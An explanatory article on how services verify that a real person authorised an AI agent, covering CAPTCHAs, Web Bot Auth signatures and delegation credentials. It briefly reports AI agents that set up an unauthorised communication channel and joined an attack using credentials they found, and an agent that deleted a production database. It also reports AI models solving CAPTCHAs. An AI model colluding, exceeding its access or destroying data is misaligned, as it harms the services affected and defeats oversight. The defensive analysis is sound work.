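# Verifying Whether a Human Stands Behind an AI Agent

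## What it means for a human to stand behind an agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as browsing, buying or calling other programs, with little step-by-step direction. Many agents act on behalf of a person or organisation, called the agent's principal, for example by booking a trip or replying to a supplier. An agent is human-backed when a real person has knowingly granted it authority and can withdraw that authority or answer for its use. The website, company or AI system that receives an agent's request (the service) has to decide whether to grant it, and that decision often depends on whether a real person is behind the request. Methods for checking this draw on cryptography, banks' identity checks on customers, and older techniques for keeping automated programs off websites.

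Suppose an agent contacts a shop that sells concert tickets and asks for 40 seats "for my user". Porcelli (2026) points out in *Clear Human Web* that a website sees a network address and a client (the program making the request), and cannot tell from these whether a person stands behind them. The shop may also have an account name, a payment card and the name the program gives for itself, which its author can set to anything. These details are enough to judge whether the payment will go through, but they don't show who the user is or what the user asked for. The same request could come from the agent of a teacher booking a class trip, a tout with thirty such agents in the queue, a fan who asked for only four seats, or someone who left a standing instruction and stopped reading the agent's messages months ago.

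Some ticket sellers already ask buyers to prove they are human. Reserved seats for the singer Ricardo Arjona's November shows in Guatemala went only to holders of World ID, according to Biometric Update's *World ID keeps concert tickets from scalpers and bots as Credentials expand*. People get a World ID by passing a biometric check, the best known of which is an iris scan. The company behind World ID has since turned the idea into a product, according to Hypebeast's *Sam Altman's Tools for Humanity Launches "Concert Kit" to Battle Ticket Scalpers*. World says 86.5% of traffic on major ticketing sites in 2024 was automated, but it has a commercial interest in that figure because it sells a product to address the problem.

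### Five questions in one

"Is there a human behind it?" runs together five questions:

1. Which agent is this, and which company or individual (its operator) runs it?
2. Did someone delegate this task to it?
3. Is that someone a real person?
4. Has the same person vouched for many other agents?
5. Does that person actually control the agent, and will they answer for what it does?

A yes to one of these questions implies little about the others. The shop may be certain that the request came from a well-known company's shopping agent but know nothing about the user, since the operator runs the same software for many people at once. The tout is a real person and can produce a genuine instruction to buy 40 tickets, so only a count of the tout's other agents would reveal the scheme. And a real person who has vouched for exactly one agent may be a stranger who took a small fee to lend their identity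 and has no interest in the concert.

Proposals differ in which of these questions they address. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) aims to let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has permission for the specific actions it attempts. This covers delegation well, but it covers personhood only as far as the user's identity is sound. The paper allows an ordinary email account as the link to the user, and a script can open such an account. The three conditions also don't limit how many agents one user may have.

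Porcelli's design takes nearly the opposite approach. The holder of a state-issued digital identity document gets a limited number of anonymous tokens and uses one at each site, and the site learns only that some person vouches for the client. The design addresses personhood and aims to limit how often each person can vouch, but it deliberately doesn't identify the agent. Porcelli acknowledges that the site can't tell whether the person who vouches is reading the page or has handed the client to a program, or whether the token's owner has rented it out or lent it to their own assistant.

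The checks now in use or on offer each verify only part of the link between a human and an agent. A signed request can identify the agent or its operator. A delegation credential is a signed statement that an agent may do certain things for a particular principal until a set time, so it links the task to that principal. Registration schemes link an agent to a named owner. Proof of personhood is evidence that a credential holder is a real human and, in most schemes, has enrolled only once. None of these checks directly measures whether the human controls the agent, so a service has to infer it.

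### Agents with nobody behind them

An agent can keep running after its owner has forgotten about it. Suppose someone sets an agent to buy seats whenever a band announces a show, then loses interest in the band but keeps paying the subscription without noticing. The agent is still formally human-backed, because a real person knowingly granted its authority and could withdraw it, but nobody is watching what it does. A credential can also outlive its agent. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports on a working group at the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, which set out to extend its existing risk framework to agents and concluded that they needed a separate one. Agents can exist for seconds or indefinitely, and anyone running one can copy it at scale. The group's list of risks includes identities that remain after an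 owner shuts the agent down, dormant credentials that an attacker can pick up, and "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change but its level of trust stays the same.

Agents also start other agents. An agent told to "sort out my weekend" may launch a subagent to buy tickets, and the shop deals only with the subagent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, raises the question of what a service needs to know about such a subagent. Writing after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which produces many of the internet's technical standards, Flanagan notes that standards work has been imprecise about the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. A person is at the top of the chain of agents, but whether permission to plan a weekend covers buying 40 concert seats is a matter of judgement, and each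 additional agent makes it harder to judge.

Sometimes the person ultimately responsible for an agent did not authorise what it did. The Kantara group's chair, John Fiske, cites an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had set up an unauthorised communication channel. Around 700 of them later joined the attack, partly by using working Hugging Face credentials they had discovered. A check that confirmed only that the operator was a known company, or only that the credentials were valid, would have let the agents through.

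In an AI-run organisation, agents make the day-to-day decisions, hold the bank login and place the orders, with a human named on the registration papers or possibly no human at all. The ticket shop would see it as just another corporate customer. The "user" in "for my user" could be a legal entity or another program.

### Why a service might care, and why it might not

Flanagan thinks liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. If an agent overspends its budget or buys something its user had ruled out, somebody bears the loss. Working out who requires knowing which parties were involved, what authority they gave and what the agent did. The ticket shop worries that the user will dispute the card payment a week later and that 40 seats will be empty on the night.

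Another reason is that some limits apply to people. A rule like "four tickets per customer" fails if one person can appear as a hundred customers, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

Another question is whether an instruction carries any authority, which is especially important when the service receiving it is itself an AI system. South and colleagues imagine a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settling a patient's claim. Unless each can verify the other, an outsider's agent could pose as the hospital's and submit fraudulent claims, or the insurer's agent could reject valid claims to guard against fraud. An agent's statement that its user has approved a request does not establish approval unless something ties the statement to the user. South and colleagues add that people may want to keep some online spaces human, admitting agents only as representatives of verified people.

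Others would put the effort elsewhere. Imperva sells protection against bots, yet its *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) argues that whether traffic fits what the business wants matters more than whether it is automated. *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, has been urging publishers to make deals in which crawlers pay for the pages they take. Flanagan, though concerned about liability, says that a service may not need to identify the agent at all, and worries about what identification would reveal about the user. Someone might ask an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That instruction reveals much more than visits to a few airline websites do, and identifiers that follow the agent from service to service would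 let somebody piece the story together.

For many requests, it seems enough to judge an agent by its payment or conduct, without checking whether a human stands behind it. If a publisher objects that crawlers copy its pages without paying, payment settles the complaint, whether or not a human is involved. A shop can slow down or block an agent that overloads its servers, whoever owns it. Concert tickets are harder, because artists often deliberately price seats below what touts would pay, so charging for them doesn't keep touts out. Conduct is not much help either, since each of a tout's agents can buy just four seats and break no rules. The same problem arises with votes, free trials, product reviews and anything else a service allots per person. Judging by conduct also fails where a blocked party can return under a new name, or where the first request does the damage. Outside cases like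 these, the loss of privacy is a good reason not to ask whether a human is behind the agent.

### Why addresses and puzzles stopped working

Websites used to rely on a cruder test, detecting automation and blocking it. Automation now accounts for most web traffic. Imperva puts its share at more than 53% in 2025, up from 51% the year before. Cloudflare (2025) found that humans made 47% of the requests for web pages on its network on 2 December 2025, which leaves 53% for programs, though the gap had been far wider in early June. By June 2026, Cloudflare's figure for bots was 57.5% of web requests, according to Shrivastava in *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance*. Prince called this the first time that bots had overtaken humans. By Imperva's count it had happened by 2024, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

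None of these figures measures how many agents have nobody behind them. AI bots, excluding Google's main crawler, made an average of only 4.2% of page requests on Cloudflare's network in 2025. Some of those requests were made for a person waiting for an answer. Visits that chatbots make in response to a user's question grew more than fifteenfold during the year, so a service that blocks all automated traffic now also blocks many of its own customers.

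Sites first identified people by network address, the number that identifies a device's or network's connection to the internet, and treated each address as one user. But many people can share an address, and Porcelli notes that sites most often challenge those who do, especially users of the anonymity network Tor. An attacker can also appear to be many households by renting residential proxies, services that route traffic through home connections. If an operator runs everyone's agents from its own data centre, the teacher's agent and the tout's agent connect from the same addresses.

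The CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, came next. Its commercial weakness appeared long before its technical one. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, described a market that resold solving software and live human labour, and argued that CAPTCHAs should now be evaluated in economic terms. Porcelli put the price as low as one dollar per thousand puzzles. The market still exists, and Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, tested seven commercial solving services with list prices from $0.10 to $5 per thousand. They found that the services got past puzzle-based defences every time.

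Software is now catching up with the paid solvers. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general-purpose AI models on ten families of interactive CAPTCHA. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on clean pages, and the runner-up solved about 74%. Scores fell when the researchers cluttered the page, and fell again when a correct answer also had to come with a believable record of clicks and drags, so puzzles still offer some protection against agents. But those models are no longer the strongest available, and a solver does not need to be large. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to solve 71.7% of 4,000 test puzzles, up from 11.4%, compared with 94.1% for humans. Before training, the model often failed because it never pressed the submit button, not because it couldn't see the puzzle. Changing the puzzles seems to help only briefly. In *CAPTCHAs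 in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026), the solver recovered after every monthly change of defence in a simulated year.

Many sites now score visitors silently instead of showing them a puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 works this way, and Ousat and colleagues found that the paid services succeeded against it only 23% of the time on average. But when the researchers gave previously rejected agents a long-used Google account and an ordinary Chrome browser with its stored history, the agents passed without retraining. The account and browser made the difference, and both can be transferred. Device checks have a similar limit. A phone maker can vouch that a request comes from a genuine phone, but an agent can run on that phone.

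Even a perfect CAPTCHA would be the wrong tool for the ticket shop, because it tests whether a human is present, not whether a human has authorised the request. It would block the teacher's agent and let through the tout who pays somebody to solve it.

### Signatures, keys and permissions

Instead of guessing from appearances, the shop can ask somebody for a statement that it can check. Digital signatures make such checks possible. A program generates a pair of mathematically linked keys, which are in effect very large numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the owner's software uses the message and the private key to compute a short code, the signature. Anyone who has the public key can check that the signature matches that exact message. If someone changes "4 tickets" to "40" on the way, the check fails. For the signature methods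 in common use, nobody has published a practical way to work out the private key from the public key with today's computers.

A valid signature is evidence that a person or program with access to the private key signed the message, but it doesn't show who or what did. The key is data, so its owner can lend it, a thief can copy it, and an agent can keep using it while the owner sleeps. The public key doesn't identify its holder either. To learn who holds the key, the shop needs a credential, which is a statement about the key holder signed by an issuer the shop already trusts. The issuer checks the person or agent before signing, so the credential is only as reliable as that check.

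South and colleagues separate two things that a credential may support: authentication, which confirms an entity's identity, and authorisation, which determines what that entity may do. (They add auditability, which means that everyone involved can verify that nobody has altered the claims and credentials.) Flanagan stresses that knowing which software is calling is a poor guide to whether it should get what it asks for, and that a service can sometimes establish that an agent has authority without learning who granted it. Suppose the ticket agent asks for 40 seats and presents a credential, from an issuer the shop trusts, that permits it to buy up to four seats for this show before Friday. The shop can sell it four and refuse the other 36 without learning the user's name. If the shop had a verified name but no stated limit, it still wouldn't know whether the agent was allowed to buy all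 40.

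## Checking which agent is calling and who runs it

A program can identify itself to a website in the user-agent string, a line of text that can accompany every request. Nobody verifies this string, so any scraper can claim to be Chrome or Googlebot, Google's search crawler, as Srinivasan (2026) points out in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*. Some agents use a browser's name for innocent reasons. Meunier and Major (2026) note in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent built on Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, may present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

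Counting user-agent strings can't show how often they are false, since a forged name looks the same as a real one. Google's Martin Splitt has warned that not everyone who claims to be Googlebot is, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*. To measure spoofing in its own traffic, the ticket shop has to compare the names with something harder to copy. For Googlebot, it can use a reverse DNS lookup, which finds the domain name registered for a network address. The share of "Googlebot" requests that come from addresses outside Google is the shop's spoofing rate for that name. This method works only for operators whose addresses the shop can recognise, and it misses any agent that calls itself Chrome.

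### A signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that replaces the self-declared name with a digital signature. It works like this:

1. The operator generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a small file, the key directory, usually at a fixed location on its own web domain.
2. For each request, the agent's software chooses which parts to sign, adds a creation time and an expiry time, and signs with the private key.
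3. The shop reads the directory's location from the request and fetches the file, unless it has a recent copy.
4. The shop picks out the key that the request specifies and checks that the signature matches and has not expired.

Here is what an order for four seats might look like, with the routine headers left out, the long codes shortened and one long header split over several lines:

```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
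Host: tickets.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:mX4k...:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://shopper.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796472000;expires=1796472060;
    keyid="q7Hd...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Rk9y...:

{"show": "friday", "seats": 4}
```

| Part of the request | What it gives the shop |
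| --- | --- |
| `POST /orders` and `Host` | The action (placing an order) and the site it is meant for |
| `Content-Digest` | A short fingerprint of the order in the last line |
| `Signature-Agent` | The domain where the operator publishes its keys |
| `Signature-Input` | The list of signed parts, a 60-second validity period starting at noon UTC on 5 December 2026, and a code that picks out the right key |
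| `Signature` | The signature itself |

Much of the protection in this example is optional. Meunier and Major require the agent to sign the location of its keys and either the shop's domain or the full address of the page. They leave out the body of the request by default, because most automated traffic only fetches pages. The shop can therefore detect a change from 4 seats to 40 only if the signature covers the fingerprint of the order. If the signature covers just the domain, anyone who copies it can attach it to any other request to the same shop until it expires. Their draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for reused signatures.

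A shop that takes orders should probably insist on more than the minimum. It can refuse a request and ask for a new signature that covers additional fields or includes a single-use number, though it then has to record which numbers have been used. Jonathan Hoyland and Cloudflare engineer Christopher Patton worried that the signature might not be secure enough by itself, so they drafted an extension that ties it to the encrypted connection carrying the request. A copied signature would then fail on any other connection.

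Whoever builds the check also has to store each key with the URL it came from. If the shop files keys by key code alone, an attacker can pass as Google. The attacker first sends a request that points to their own directory, and the shop saves the key it finds there. The attacker then signs a second request with the same key but gives Google's URL. The shop finds the saved key and credits the request to Google without fetching Google's directory, and Google has no way to notice or stop this.

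A check can also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as an outage at the operator's directory. Meunier and Major advise services to keep "unverified" separate from "invalid" and to treat "unverified" as one signal among several.

### From Cloudflare's network to the IETF

Rijo reports that Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025 and built signatures into its own bot programme that July. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) formed a working group in October 2025. Its announcement, *WG Action*, describes automated clients that might authenticate as belonging to a particular company or product.

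At the group's meeting in Montréal the next month, according to notes from the IETF (2025), several engineers, including Eric Rescorla and Martin Thomson, wanted the group to understand the problem and define use cases first, and the chairs skipped the detailed proposals. Brian Campbell suggested that an existing method that uses fewer resources, in which both sides authenticate while setting up the encrypted connection, would work better. Hoyland warned that anyone can host someone else's public key at their own URL. The current draft addresses this by requiring every signature to cover the location of the signer's keys, so a copycat can't claim another operator's signed requests. Operators can also sign the directory itself to prove that they hold the private keys.

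The agenda for the group's July 2026 meeting gave 40 minutes to the signature draft and 40 to an alternative proposal (IETF, 2026). *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) would let a site separate wanted from unwanted bots, and limit their request rates, without tying a request to a specific sender. The group adopted the signature draft as a working document on 1 September 2026, but that doesn't make it a standard. The group can still change the text, and the September version expires on 5 March 2027.

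Agent identity was a recurring theme at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan describes a joint session of the groups for OAuth, a widely used protocol for giving one program limited access to an account on another, and for workload identity, which concerns how running programs identify themselves to each other. A separate exploratory session covered tracing delegation and interactions between agents. The distinction between a piece of software and its running copies came up in the joint session. Web Bot Auth largely leaves it to operators whether to make that distinction. Meunier and Major recommend that operators use different keys for agents they want to tell apart, but a thousand copies of one agent can sign with the same key.

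### What a valid signature leaves open

In Web Bot Auth, a valid signature ties the covered parts of a request to a key published at a particular URL. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. If the URL belongs to a company the shop knows, the shop can reasonably infer who the operator is. If the domain is unfamiliar, the shop learns only that the same party has come back. Signatures are much more useful for admitting known agents than for blocking bad ones, because an operator can abandon one URL and set up another. A tout whose agents the shop has blocked can return the next morning with a new domain and a valid signature.

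Sometimes the signature identifies neither the operator nor the user. According to Rijo, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents, signs its browser traffic with a single service key. The shop can tell that the request came through Amazon's service but not which customer runs the agent. Amazon plans to introduce keys for individual customers.

The protocol deliberately leaves out the user. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a particular person, because websites could use it to track them. If the teacher and the tout both use ChatGPT's agent, their requests carry the same OpenAI signature, and a shop that blocks the agent because of the tout also blocks the teacher. Adding a second signature doesn't solve this. In an example from the draft, Alice's agent signs a request and passes it to a remote browser, which adds its own signature. The shop can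 verify that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it. Showing who authorised what requires a delegation credential. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, have proposed a framework called Trusted Agent Delegation to make the people behind shared agents visible to sites, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*.

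The protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can only remove it from the directory, and each service keeps accepting the key until its saved copy of the directory expires. The sample directory in the draft allows services to keep a copy for a day. Short expiry times limit what someone can do with a copied request, but a thief with the key can sign new ones.

An agent may behave differently from one request to the next, even when the right party holds the right key. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *AI Identity* that an AI model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies an agent's identity cannot guarantee its behavior.

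### Which agents identify themselves

Signing is voluntary, and some operators that have adopted it don't sign every request. ChatGPT's agent signs its outgoing requests. Google signs only some requests from Google-Agent, its system for fetching pages on a user's instruction, and advises sites to keep network addresses and reverse DNS as their main check, Search Engine Journal reports. A shop that rejected every unsigned request under Google-Agent's name would therefore reject some real ones. Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents has passed 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update. This suggests growing interest among operators, but the directory includes only those that came forward, so it is little help in estimating what share of all agents identify themselves.

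Many agents inside companies have no identity of their own to declare. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities. Another 45.6% give them shared API keys (secret codes that let one program use another), and the rest give them credentials made for people. When such an agent calls an outside service, even its owner may struggle to tell which agent made the request.

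Agents that work through a customer's login are even harder to spot. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes how an agent collects the customer's password and one-time code, then signs in. To the site, this looks like an ordinary human login, and if an order goes wrong, the logs show that the customer placed it. Descope sells an alternative to this arrangement. An agent that operates the browser on the user's own computer can also share the user's network address and stored logins. It could sign its requests, but its key might then have to be stored on that computer, where the user or malicious software could copy it.

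Most web requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major warn that a missing one doesn't show whether the sender is automated or human, or whether it is trying to evade anything.

### The power of the list-keeper

Since a signature doesn't show whether an agent deserves access, many sites rely on somebody else's list of approved agents. Cloudflare keeps one list of verified bots and another of signed agents. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that a verified bot generally works for the company that owns it, as a search crawler does, while a signed agent generally takes directions from individual users. To join the signed-agent list, an operator applies to Cloudflare and agrees to its policy, and the platform that runs the agent signs its requests. The first signed agents on the list were ChatGPT's agent, Block's Goose and two remote-browser services, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

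Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports the signatures but objects to this arrangement. Cloudflare decides who qualifies, sets minimum traffic levels and removes inactive entries, which puts new and niche agents at a disadvantage. Nemethi accepts that this is quality control for Cloudflare's customers but argues that it is also gatekeeping for the web as a whole. A related concern involves tools other than shopping agents. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble (2026), in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, defends automated access to public information as a central benefit of an open internet, because people use it to find, preserve and analyse online material. A volunteer who archives web pages may have neither the traffic nor the time to qualify for a company's list.

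Cloudflare defends the list by saying that its customers asked for a more precise way to admit particular agents while still blocking bad actors. Lee points out that operators can apply through a form, that anyone can see the directory and the traffic of each entry, and that site owners choose how to treat the listed agents. Akamai also checks signatures, and its *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes a similar service whose customers decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block a verified bot. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a file in which an agent service publishes its purpose, expected request rate and keys, to make agents easier to find without a single registry of approved names.

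The reply is convincing about the protocol, since any site can fetch a key and verify a signature without asking Cloudflare, but less convincing about the lists. A small shop is unlikely to research 800 agents itself, so it will probably accept whatever its network provider recommends. To avoid turning away good customers, a shop could admit listed agents quickly and check unlisted ones more slowly instead of refusing them.

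### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity began with an agent that did not identify itself. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an Assistant that can shop in a user's password-protected Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity then declined to adopt a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon alleges that Perplexity broke an earlier agreement to pause agentic shopping and disguised the Assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, as Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports.

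Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The court found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

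The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals disagreed and vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Act applies to AI agents. Much of the decision depended on how the Assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site, according to the passage of the opinion in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The judges concluded that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to succeed under either law. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes that the institute and the American Civil Liberties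 Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading.

The decision does not settle whether agents must identify themselves. The court limited it to the facts then before it and set no broader principle about AI agents or their liability under other laws, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. It also sent the case back to the lower court for further proceedings. Still, if the user is the one accessing the site, it seems to matter little under this particular law that the Assistant did not identify itself. A site that wants agents to identify themselves may have to rely on its contracts, its technical defences or better treatment for agents that do.

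Large companies have since started blocking agents. Amazon blocked Meta's personal agent, Muse, in September 2026, and JPMorgan Chase stopped outside agents from directly accessing customer accounts in October, Help Net Security reports. United Airlines said in November that it would also block unauthorised agents, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*. An operator that expects its agent to be blocked by name has a reason to leave the name off. At the Montréal meeting, Thomson had described the problem as partly one of offering bots a higher level of service, which would give their operators a reason to have them sign. Delta Air Lines lets agents book through customers' authenticated accounts and holds the customers responsible for authorising and overseeing the transactions. This removes the incentive to hide the agent, but a shared login can't show whether a customer who disputes a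 booking asked for it.

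## Tying the agent to its user with a delegation credential

The quickest way to let an agent act for someone is to give it that person's password. People already do this with personal and work accounts, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Then no one can tell from the logs whether the owner or the agent acted. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* also raises this problem for government agencies.

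Giving the agent a secret code instead of a password doesn't help much. Many such codes are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. NIST notes that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that a typical API key gives broad access to a service and can't be limited to one task.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An agent that impersonates its user receives some of the user's rights, and the service can't tell the agent from the user when the agent uses those rights. An agent with delegated rights keeps its own identity, and the service can see who is acting and for whom. A delegation credential records that relationship in a form the service can check.

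### Three linked tokens

The framework that South and colleagues propose builds on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. A company that runs such a login, called an OpenID provider, confirms who the user is and issues a signed ID token with information about them. South and colleagues keep this token and add two more, one about the agent and one about the permission. The whole process has four steps:

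1. The user logs in to the provider and receives an ID token.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider, and the agent gets an ID token of its own.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to both ID tokens and sets out what the agent may do and until when.
4. The agent presents all three to the shop.

For the order of four seats, the delegation token might contain the following. South and colleagues don't fix a format, so the field names here are only illustrative:

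```
{
  "user_id_token":  "sha-256:51be...",
  "agent_id_token": "sha-256:c07a...",
  "audience": "https://tickets.example",
  "may": {"buy_seats": 4, "show": "friday", "max_total_usd": 240},
  "expires": 1796947200,
  "revocation": "https://id.example/status/7741"
}
```

The first two lines are fingerprints of the ID tokens, so nobody can move the permission to another user or agent. The expiry time is the start of Friday 11 December 2026, and the last line is an address where the shop can check whether the user has withdrawn the permission. The user's signature covers all of it. The provider also has to vouch for the user's public key so that the shop knows whose signature it is.

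The agent's ID token can hold only an identifier or a longer description that includes what the agent can't do. South and colleagues describe a doctor who uses a text-only agent on a telemedicine portal. The agent can't process a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the available information. If the token had listed this limitation, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

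Few people manage their own signing keys, so a phone, a browser or the agent's vendor would probably hold the key and ask the user to approve each grant. South and colleagues suggest that vendors could register agents automatically in the background, and that AI companies could act as OpenID providers. This would make the system much easier to use, but it would also let the company that runs an agent produce most of the evidence that a user authorised it, so a shop should trust that evidence only as much as it trusts the company.

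### What the shop checks

When the agent presents its tokens, the shop should make six checks before it sells anything:

1. Verify the signatures on all three tokens, and confirm that the fingerprints in the delegation token match the two ID tokens.
2. Decide whether it trusts the issuer. The shop should get the issuer's public key from an address it already associates with that issuer, because a forger can put a key of their own inside a token.
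3. Check the expiry time and the intended recipient. A token meant for a hotel should not work at a ticket shop.
4. Find out whether the user has revoked the permission.
5. Compare the order with the scope, meaning the actions and limits that the token allows.
6. Confirm that whoever is presenting the tokens holds the agent's private key.

Without the sixth check, the credential is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it. One existing way to do this check is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which NIST recommends as a defense against token theft. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the agent's public key into the token. With every request, the agent then signs a short statement containing the web address, the time and a single-use number. A thief who copies the token but not the private key can't sign that statement. Signing the request itself, as Web Bot Auth does, could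 offer the same protection if the agent used the same key.

For the fifth check, the shop must track how many seats the agent has already ordered, as well as compare each order with the limit. Otherwise, an agent with permission for four seats could send ten orders of four, each within the limit. If the orders arrive together, the shop may approve all of them before it has recorded the first. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the same flaw in company payments, where two simultaneous requests are checked against the same balance and both go through. Their company, ChainIT, sells a system that reserves part of the budget before it approves a payment. The shop can do this without buying anything if it deducts seats from the credential's allowance in the same step as it accepts the order.

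### Turning an instruction into limits

The instruction "Four seats for Friday, no more than $240" translates easily into fields that a computer can compare, unlike "Sort out my weekend." South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as drafting a report, from limits on resources, such as a folder or a website. They recommend relying mainly on resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce those without interpreting anything. A plain-language instruction can guide the agent, but they consider it too ambiguous to be the only safeguard.

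South and colleagues propose a compromise in which an AI model drafts the formal rules. A user might write that the agent can use the files for one project but not the financial folders. The model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders, which the user corrects and approves. They acknowledge that users may miss small translation errors, especially in a long list, and that rules go out of date as new folders appear. The system could instead ask the user about each unusual action, but people who get too many prompts start to approve them without reading.

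Leaving limits out of a delegation credential can allow serious damage. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems* describes a case from May 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. An AI agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database and its backups. PocketOS's chief executive blamed a blanket permission that let the agent run deletion commands without anyone's approval. Nobody had stolen anything, and a delegation credential with the same blanket permission would have passed every check.

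### From one agent to the next

In the weekend example, the shop deals with a subagent that the user has never heard of. OAuth token exchange, the method that Jones and colleagues define, can produce a credential for this case. Suppose that Maya has authorised an assistant, and the assistant starts a ticket agent. The ticket agent sends two tokens to an authorisation server, a program that issues access tokens. The "subject token" represents Maya, on whose behalf the agent is asking, and the "actor token" represents the ticket agent itself. If the server approves, it returns a new token whose contents might look like this:

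```
{
  "iss": "https://id.example",
  "aud": "https://tickets.example",
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://shopper.example/ticket-agent",
    "act": {"sub": "https://shopper.example/assistant"}
  },
  "scope": "buy:friday:max-4-seats",
  "exp": 1796475600
}
```

The outer "sub" field identifies the subject, Maya. The first "act" field identifies the current actor, and the "act" field nested inside it identifies the previous actor, the assistant. If the ticket agent had sent Maya's token without an actor token, the result would have been impersonation, because the new token would not have identified any agent. The server can also check an optional field in Maya's original token, "may_act", which specifies who is allowed to act for her.

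Authority should only shrink as it passes down the chain. Otsuka and colleagues express this as a rule that each step must narrow the permitted actions and never widen them. Here is how it might work for Maya's weekend:

| | Maya to the assistant | The assistant to the ticket agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Book a weekend away | Buy seats for Friday's show |
| Sites | Five travel and ticket sites | tickets.example |
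| Spending limit | $600 | $240 |
| Seats | Up to 4 | Up to 4 |
| Valid for | A week | One hour |
| May pass authority on | Yes, once | No |

If the assistant requests a token for 40 seats, the server compares the request with Maya's grant and refuses. But the standard leaves this comparison to the server's policy, and a server with a lax policy could issue a token broader than the one it received.

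Some tokens enforce the narrowing mathematically. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of research on limiting what agents can do, mention a system that uses macaroons, tokens to which any holder can add restrictions. Let H(k, m) be a short code computed from a secret key k and a message m, by a method that nobody can practically run backwards. The issuer starts with a secret key k and computes

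s₀ = H(k, token number)

To add a restriction, the holder uses the last code as the key for the next one:

s₁ = H(s₀, "only tickets.example")
s₂ = H(s₁, "at most 4 seats")

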